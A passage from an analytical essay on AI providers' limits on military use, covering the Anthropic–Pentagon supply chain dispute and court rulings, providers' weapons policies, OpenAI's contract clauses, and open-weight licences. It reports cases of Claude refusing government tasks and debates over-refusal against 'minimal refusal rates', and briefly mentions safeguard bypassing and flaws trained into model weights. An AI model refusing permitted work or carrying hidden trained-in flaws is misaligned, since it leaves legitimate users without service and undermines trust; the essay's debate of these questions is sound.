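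Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On its face, this covered even companies that used Claude only for work unrelated to defense.

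On 3 March Hegseth followed up with a formal determination that Claude presented a supply chain risk, relying on two laws and a four-page memo by Michael. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, but removal has been slow. Bot Mutiny dates the order to 6 March, and the San Francisco court dates it to 5 March.

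Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because challenges under one of the laws can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2010 law about military computer systems. The law defines this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition.

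Her reasons are directly relevant to the argument from dependence. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The model's files change only when someone replaces them with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test first. The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque.

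That left the question of trust, and Lin examined why the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. In his memo, Michael complained that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment to the US Constitution. They had also acted without giving it a proper chance to respond, and the record did not show that they had considered any milder measure.

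The order does not reject the argument from democratic authority. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and an earlier order had left it free to switch vendors, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. But Lin found it unlawful to use state power to punish a supplier far beyond the contract in dispute.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to "deny" or disrupt its use.

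Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key verbs "manipulate" and "deny" their ordinary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports these as to arrange, operate or control with skill, and to refuse to allow. Neither requires a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain things. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition depends on what the company does.

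The majority also addressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model. It reasoned that the Pentagon will want newer versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each version in training. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, since a provider that cannot turn off a deployed model still decides which requests the next one will refuse.

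Katsas also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that the dispute over the foreign operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The evidence of refusals is weaker than it sounds. The best-known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

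On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. On procedure, it held that notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion were enough, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It also allowed Hegseth to exclude Anthropic completely instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

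Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces the closing passage of the opinion, which states the argument from democratic authority almost in full. Katsas described the danger that a constrained model shuts down and makes an operation fail, and the danger that an unconstrained one invents targets for lethal force. He wrote that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

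Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the Act. She argued that "manipulate" must mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority's definition, she argued, would cover turning a doorknob. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. In her view, Congress did not write the Act for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

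Henderson probably has the better reading of the text. Every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests, including those for help with biological weapons, so they all manipulate their products in the majority's sense of the word. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but these requirements restrain him little if a court defers heavily to his findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling lets the government use a law against espionage to force contract terms on suppliers.

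The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower 2010 law. They disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and each account fits some of the facts. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. Lin's finding of retaliation also explains why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, which the contract dispute does not.

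For now, the 2018 designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin's ruling removed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said at the time of her ruling that the government was expected to appeal.

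On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians are among the request's backers, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

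### Objections and replies

Neither court decided what a provider owes. Even on the majority's reading, Anthropic broke no law by keeping its two restrictions, and the government did not use any power to compel it to sell. The view that providers should accept any lawful use therefore still needs a moral argument, and critics have challenged several parts of that argument.

The military's dependence on a supplier is less of a reason to reject the supplier's limits when they are known in advance, because they are much easier to plan around than a sudden withdrawal. Soldiers already plan around the limits of their equipment, such as a helicopter's maximum load. Anthropic's restrictions had been in its contracts from the start, and Amodei defended the one on autonomous warfare partly by arguing that the product was too unreliable for the job.

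Supporters of this view reply that a helicopter's maximum load does not change with its manufacturer's opinions. They have a point, given how often providers replace their models. But the Pentagon could address this problem without requiring providers to accept every lawful use. A contract could fix the limits for its whole term, require long notice before any withdrawal and give the Pentagon time to test each new version. The Pentagon could also buy from several providers, and Michael himself has complained that it relied on one.

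A harder problem is that, under an "any lawful use" clause, the customer's own lawyers usually make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier who would disagree may never learn what they decided. The law may also have gaps. Amodei told Michael that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". IHL also has no rule that specifically bans autonomous weapons.

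Defenders of the view answer that someone has to interpret the law, and that a company has neither better lawyers nor purer motives than a government. They say legislators should fill any gaps in the law. This answer works best where courts and legislators check the executive, which they do less in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that courts must separate genuine security judgements from pretexts before they defer.

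Elections also do little for many of the people whom IHL protects. American voters can punish a president for a reckless war, but the families of the girls killed at the school in Minab cannot. They depend on the attacking state to apply the law honestly, and on other people to object when it does not. Democratic authority is therefore a good reason for a company not to run a war, but a weaker reason for it to help with every part of one.

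The argument weakens further when the customer is a state that breaks the law. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024 over alleged crimes in war, and both governments reject the accusations. Each would tell a supplier that its uses were lawful. When Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, it could cite its own terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Under a contract that allowed any lawful use, it would have had to argue about whose law applied and whether the unit had broken it.

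People who hold this view have two replies. The first is that the word "lawful" still excludes war crimes, so a provider that learns of one may stop supplying its model, and in some cases must. This helps only if the provider finds out about the crime, which is unlikely on a classified network it cannot see into. The second is that governments also use sanctions and export controls to decide which foreign armies their companies may supply. Those controls can keep American models from hostile states, but they follow foreign policy as well as the law of war, and a government may be slow to restrict an ally.

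The view has least to offer on users who serve no state. The volunteer maker in a Kyiv basement and the farmer who wants to look for mines have no government contract. They use a hosted model under its public usage policy, which the provider has to write. Supporters of this view can say that the criminal law of the user's country sets the limits here too. But a volunteer in Russia who builds attack drones for the other side may also be acting within his country's law. A provider that followed only local law would have to help both volunteers, and one that helped only the Ukrainian would be making the kind of choice about a war that this view reserves for governments.

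## The view that providers should keep limits of their own

A provider that has to write rules for the volunteer maker and the farmer could apply some of them to governments too. People who hold the second of the four views think it should, even when what a government asks for is legal.

### Why a maker might refuse a lawful use

A developer sees its model fail far more often than any single customer does. It runs the tests, reads the complaints and learns which tricks get past the safeguards. The Pentagon's contract documents suggest that it considers this knowledge worth buying. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under US freedom of information law. The pages cover the agreements, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. All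 four companies promised to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, run exercises with its staff and forecast the risks of coming models. One passage refers to the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft".

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies. She prefers to rely on independent assessors. A seller should not be the only judge of its product. But Anthropic's warning is more believable because it was against a use the company could have been paid for, even if a reputation for caution is also worth money.

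A provider's knowledge of its own model matters more when the military using it does less testing. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to evaluate major weapons and assess the danger to civilians. The center also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to check them properly.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gives a separate reason for each of Anthropic's two exceptions. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. He calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and says fully autonomous ones may be critical too. But he thinks today's models are "simply not reliable enough",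 and says he will not knowingly supply a product that puts troops and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it did not accept. This exception could lapse once models improve and proper oversight is in place.

Amodei's other objection is to mass domestic surveillance, and it grows stronger as models improve. He considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and says that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do so for millions of people. Better engineering could not make this exception unnecessary, but Congress could by forbidding the practice.

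Both exceptions are narrow. The surveillance exception protects Americans but not an Iranian whose messages an analyst reads, because Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons exception does not cover a model that suggests targets to an officer. Claude could have done everything it reportedly did in Iran without falling under either. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school. A provider may know where its model tends to fail but not what the model did in a particular operation.

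The right to decline work is less controversial. In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon still gave Google a classified contract two months later.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French provider Mistral, accepts that a company should choose whom it works with, but he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." This position is hard to defend. A company that turns away a customer because of what the customer might do is already judging uses, and selling with conditions at least lets the customer use the product for other purposes. If the Pentagon dislikes the conditions, it has a good reason to buy elsewhere, but that does not show that the supplier owes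 it a product without them.

### What the public rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, has more detailed rules on weapons than any other major provider's public policy. It bans designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons and explosives, including "retrofitted hardware" meant to deliver lethal force, such as a hobby drone carrying a bomb. It also bans software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and putting weapons on drones or other unmanned platforms.

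The soldier and the volunteer maker with the wobbling drone therefore break the policy, while the farmer and the aid volunteer may ask the same question. If the farmer lets the model fly the drone without approving its commands, a different rule requires that someone qualified be able to watch the aircraft and stop it at any time.

The policy bans battlefield management alongside facial recognition, as a way of tracking people without their consent. It bans interference with military bases as an attack on critical infrastructure, in the same category as attacks on power grids and water treatment plants. Under IHL, however, a military base is a textbook military objective, and attackers often have to track enemy forces to verify a target. Anthropic's public rules are therefore meant to keep ordinary users out of the fighting altogether, on either side and whether or not an attack would be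 lawful.

In a contract with a government customer, Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. An older version of its *Usage Policy* already contained this exception.

Suppose Yukhno's volunteers in Kyiv and engineers at a defence ministry ask Claude for the same change to the same attack drone. The volunteers break Anthropic's rules, but the ministry does not if its contract permits weapons work. The volunteers cannot get such a contract, because the clause that allows them covers only government customers. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards, but its policy names no such programme for people who build weapons.

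Providers have good reasons to treat a ministry differently. It has a legal duty to review new weapons, and its commanders may face trial, while an anonymous account that claims to be a Kyiv workshop could belong to anyone. But a ministry's drone and a workshop's drone may do the same harm. Treating ministries differently also means that most of Anthropic's published bans are not red lines, because a ban is a red line only if it applies under every government contract. A reader of the public policy cannot tell which bans do.

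Rival companies' rules differ considerably, although their products are similar. The rules appear in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok.

| Provider | Date of policy | Rules on weapons and war | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
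| Anthropic | In force since 12 November 2026 | Bans weapon design, weapon software, arming drones, battlefield management and interference with military bases | Tailored contracts, for governments only |
| OpenAI | In force since 20 November 2026 | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. National security uses need OpenAI's approval. | Case by case, for approved partners |
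| Google | Last changed 17 December 2024 | Bans content that facilitates violence, but does not name weapons or military use | Possible where large public benefits outweigh the harm |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | In force since 14 August 2026 | Bans developing biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, and critically harming human life. Does not name conventional weapons or military use. | None stated for governments |
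| Mistral AI | In force since 28 November 2025 | Bans content related to "weapons development, military and warfare" | Does not apply to models on a customer's or partner's servers, or to open models |

Small differences in wording can matter to a volunteer. OpenAI's ban on procuring weapons would apply to someone who only compares prices of attack drones for a brigade, whereas Anthropic's policy forbids only illegal purchases. Mistral's rule is the oddest because, read literally, it would bar a pupil from using the company's chatbot for an essay on the battle of Verdun. Yet the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, which AFP lists as Mistral customers, can avoid the rule by running the model on their own servers.

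### The loosening since 2024

OpenAI and Google used to rule out much more. Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. The company removed the phrase in an update that it described in its changelog as an effort to make its policies clearer. By February 2026, it was putting a custom ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which has 3 million civilian and military users, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

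In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to design AI for weapons or for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons* quotes the explanation from executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who wrote that AI had become a "general-purpose technology" and that democracies should lead its development. In April 2026 more than 580 employees urged the company to refuse classified military work. Google confirmed its classified deal with the Pentagon a day later, The Next Web reported.

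The executives had a point, because a company cannot keep a general-purpose model out of war by declining to build weapons. But the new position also allowed Google to take a Pentagon contract that summer, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during its own talks with the Pentagon. Critics take this history as a sign that companies keep such limits only until they hurt business. The main evidence against this is that Anthropic kept its last two exceptions even though it lost its Pentagon business and was designated a supply chain risk.

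OpenAI has also tightened its rule on national security uses, all of which require the company's review and approval under a revision announced in October 2026. It now allows, with approval, the military work that it once prohibited.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The company claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But it published only part of the contract, and the contract's wording is weaker than the red lines.

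The opening clause lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) finds no real limit in these conditions. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and the Pentagon decides what its operations require and could probably set the protocols too.

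The next promise is that the model will not direct autonomous weapons by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds a contractual duty to obey any rule that already requires human control of a particular weapon, but it forbids nothing where no such rule exists. IHL does not specifically ban autonomous weapons, so the limit depends heavily on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic had wanted a limit that did not depend on that policy. The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same authorities.

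The contract then cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, with its date of 25 January 2023, and states that AI in such systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy that creates no new obligation. The date is OpenAI's best evidence that the parties had a particular version in mind. But the sentence is about testing, so it would at most preserve the testing rules, and the Pentagon could still change its policy on human control.

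The clauses on surveillance improved after publication. The February text required the Pentagon to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with several intelligence laws. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. After public criticism, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, under which the system may not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with data bought from companies, which was the example Amodei had given.

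Critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long collected Americans' data while spying on foreigners and defended this as lawful "incidental" collection, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on Americans from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can check his point against the published clauses, which do not define surveillance.

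OpenAI also said publicly that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so that later changes would not loosen the contract's limits. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

Howard and Versweyveld argue that under American law "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the system. They rely partly on a 1996 Supreme Court case about savings banks whose contracts required them to follow applicable statutes and regulations. The court held that this meant obeying new laws as they came into force. Parties can write a clause that fixes the law at the date of signing, but OpenAI has not published one.

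Another case they cite helps their argument less. In 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a couple's free lifetime railway passes because Congress had since banned free passes. The ruling shows that a new prohibition can defeat an old promise, but the concern with OpenAI's contract is that a new law or policy might permit more. Nothing in the ruling prevents the Pentagon from promising to do less than the law allows.

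Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the US government. A flat ban on a particular use, like the one Anthropic wanted, would at least avoid the question of which year's law applies. Based on the wording made public so far, Howard and Versweyveld are probably right that OpenAI did not secure what it described.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of the safety software and assigns its own security-cleared staff to the project, though these measures may not let it verify how the Pentagon uses the model. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. The amended contract that The Intercept obtained lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, so some of the staff it counts as a safeguard may also be helping military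 operations succeed. The contract has a section on system oversight, but the government redacted all of it.

Google's terms appear weaker still. Under Google's contract, The Next Web reported, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home, or let it run autonomous weapons or choose targets unless people supervise it properly. But The Decoder reported that the contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government operations. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the language on limits "aspirational".

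In July, OpenAI replaced its short list with a longer account of what it will support, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. The principles rule out help with war crimes and other gross violations of IHL, a limit that protects foreigners as well as Americans. They do not rule out targeting. They also allow a system to take some actions without a human decision on each one, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the length of the deployment. This might permit a weapon that picks its own targets within those bounds. The principles are therefore hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unqualified promise in February not to direct autonomous weapons, although OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the two consistent.

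### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

When a contract permits every lawful use, the model's own refusals may be the main remaining limit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, under which the company was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, P00003.

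OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. It says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow.

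A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This is narrower than OpenAI's denial, because an earlier signed version could have contained the phrase. The version of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the text beneath it is redacted. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its reporting should be read with some caution, but most of the doubt comes from the government's changing answers. It remains unclear whether OpenAI signed a contract containing the phrase, though OpenAI has confirmed that the Pentagon asked for it.

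The request for "minimal refusal" could have an innocent explanation. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military planner would have little use for a model that always refused. But Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The phrase covers both refusals to help with a lawful strike and refusals to help with a war crime.

In a reply to Amnesty International in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it prohibits the use of its services for war crimes and designs its commercial models to avoid facilitating serious abuses. OpenAI has not made public how far the same standards of behaviour apply to the Mission Models.

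### When another supplier takes the work

Opponents of company limits argue that Anthropic's refusal did little except change who supplied the Pentagon. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the same day. The Pentagon then made classified agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" (The Decoder, *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). By September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic, its chief technology officer confirmed (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). If the new suppliers accept weaker limits, the people Anthropic wanted to protect could end up worse off than if it had signed and argued its case as a supplier.

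Part of the reply is moral. A pharmacist who thinks a prescription is dangerous need not fill it just because there is another pharmacy across the road. This analogy supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but it does not show that refusing helped anyone.

The evidence on that is mixed. The 90 per cent figure covers classified AI work of every kind, so it does not show that another company's model now controls an autonomous weapon or monitors Americans. Amodei had also said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions were not holding back the military's use of Claude. Replacing Claude took months, which gave legislators time to act, but Axios reported in late April that Congress had stalled.

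One provider's refusal may also improve the terms that its competitors obtain. OpenAI announced the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and strengthened its wording on surveillance within days. Google's contract mentions the same two uses. These clauses might have appeared even if Anthropic had given in, but its public refusal gave reporters and employees something to compare them with. So far, though, competitors' limits on these uses have been less firm than Anthropic's.

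Company limits would have more effect if several leading providers kept the same ones, because the Pentagon could not simply switch to another provider. Leading providers did not keep the same limits in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose", and that Anthropic was the only AI lab that had refused. Legislation would be more dependable than relying on competitors to keep the same limits, and OpenAI said in July that it supports legal safeguards on some of the riskiest military uses. A statute could also satisfy people who think elected governments should set the limits.

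Even if all the companies that host models agreed on limits, there would still be a large gap, because those limits wouldn't cover models that people can download and run themselves. Reflection, one of the companies with a classified agreement, makes open-source AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. If Claude refuses to help the volunteer maker in Kyiv, he can download an open-weight model the same evening and ask that instead.

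## The view that released models should be free for any use

People who hold the third view see nothing wrong with the volunteer's download. They think a developer that publishes a model's weights should not distinguish between soldiers and farmers in the licence.

### The case for release without limits

Much of the argument for this view concerns the risk of depending on a foreign supplier. In March 2025, the United States briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme, after the two countries' presidents quarrelled in public. A president could put similar pressure on an AI provider, or the provider could choose to withdraw services, as Microsoft did from an Israeli intelligence unit. Neither could take away a released model already stored on a server in Kyiv. Countries that cannot train a large model of their own gain the most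 from this protection.

Aid groups also have reason to want the files, because a field office may need to translate interviews with torture survivors, or sort a list of missing people by village, where the internet fails for days. If staff send those records to a hosted model abroad, a hacker or a foreign court may get hold of them. Gupta explains in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that running the model on the organisation's own hardware avoids this risk, but renting the same open model from a cloud company gives up that protection. Amazon (2026) used the same argument to promote Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, and wrote that customers want to be in control of their AI.

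Supporters also appeal to the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998. The Initiative calls software open source only if its licence meets the definition's conditions. The licence must not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict use "in a specific field of endeavor", so it cannot ban use in war or in business.

Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, gave a reason for such rules in a 1999 essay. The University of California, Berkeley, had released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Apartheid ended, but the ban stayed in the licence, and anyone who built on the program had to pass it on. Software often combines hundreds of parts by different people. If each author excluded users they disapproved of, few people could be sure they were allowed to run the result.

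Running the largest models without depending on a company is expensive. Ergo's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and a server that can run it costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to Gupta. A defence ministry pays more than that for one cruise missile, but an aid group would probably have to choose a much smaller model or rent a server, and renting would make it dependent on a company again.

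Releasing a model openly also doesn't always favour the weaker side in a war. Russian developers already adapt open models for Russia's army, which has less access than Ukraine's to hosted American models, so open weights may well help the larger side more in that war. Supporters can reply that equal access, like IHL, favours neither side. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer recommend release as a way to protect the weaker side.

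An army also cannot learn what is in a model just by having its files. The computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users of an open-weight model may not know how its developer built it or whether it sends data home. Keeping the computer offline stops the model from sending data but does not remove a flaw that someone trained into the weights. A Ukrainian unit using a Chinese model might reasonably fear such a flaw.

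### What the licences say about war

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences cover many of the best-known open-weight models. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims all warranties. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change. Neither has terms about weapons or armed forces, so a defence ministry has the same rights as any other user.

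Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, with an acceptable use policy that forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and separately forbids weapon development. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model of December 2024 ruled out military use "in any way", but a month later the company released its next major model, R1, under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

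OpenAI's rules for the same user depend on which of its models he uses. The volunteer maker breaks them if he asks ChatGPT about his attack drone, but if he asks gpt-oss on his own computer, he only has to follow Apache 2.0 and a very short usage policy that requires him to obey applicable law.

Amazon's terms for Ergo fall between Meta's and these. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a custom licence that permits commercial use and modification, but users must always follow an acceptable use policy. The policy bans uses ranging from fraud to attacks on other people's systems, and users may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Cornelißen mentions no rule on weapons or armed forces.

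Forkast reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model under a modified MIT licence. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training.

| Model | Licence | Weapons and armed forces | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta, US) | Meta's own | Bans military use, espionage and weapon development. Meta grants exceptions to some governments. | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |
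| gpt-oss (OpenAI, US) | Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy | Not mentioned | Users must obey applicable law |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Amazon's own | None in Cornelißen's account | Bans attacks on other systems and getting around safeguards. Large hosting companies need a contract. |
| DeepSeek (China) | MIT, since R1 in January 2025 | Not mentioned. The first V3 licence banned military use. | Keep the copyright notice |
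| Qwen3 (Alibaba, China) | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | Keep notices and mark changes |
| Kimi K3, the basis of K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Modified MIT, according to Forkast | Not mentioned in the standard MIT text | In the version for the earlier K2, the largest commercial users had to display the model's name |
| Mistral Large (France) | Apache 2.0 for Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4 | Not mentioned. Mistral's ban on military content exempts open models, which include Large 4. | Keep notices and mark changes |

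Russian developers who adapt Llama for their army break its terms, but they can adapt DeepSeek's R1 or Qwen3 for the same purpose without breaking those models' terms.

Companies write much more exact restrictions when their own revenue is at stake. Under Ergo's licence, a business that sells access to models and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year "must enter into a separate written agreement with Amazon" before it offers Ergo, according to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026). Amazon sells Ergo through its own cloud, so the clause lets it decide which large competitors may sell it too. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has a similar clause that starts at $10 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has none. A company with such a clause can hardly say that it leaves out a military ban because open licences should never restrict use. The clause could also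 help enforce a military ban, since Amazon could require large hosting companies to refuse to serve certain armed forces.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a tool that answers questions on military subjects. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team took an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, a small model even then, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for planning and simulated training. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

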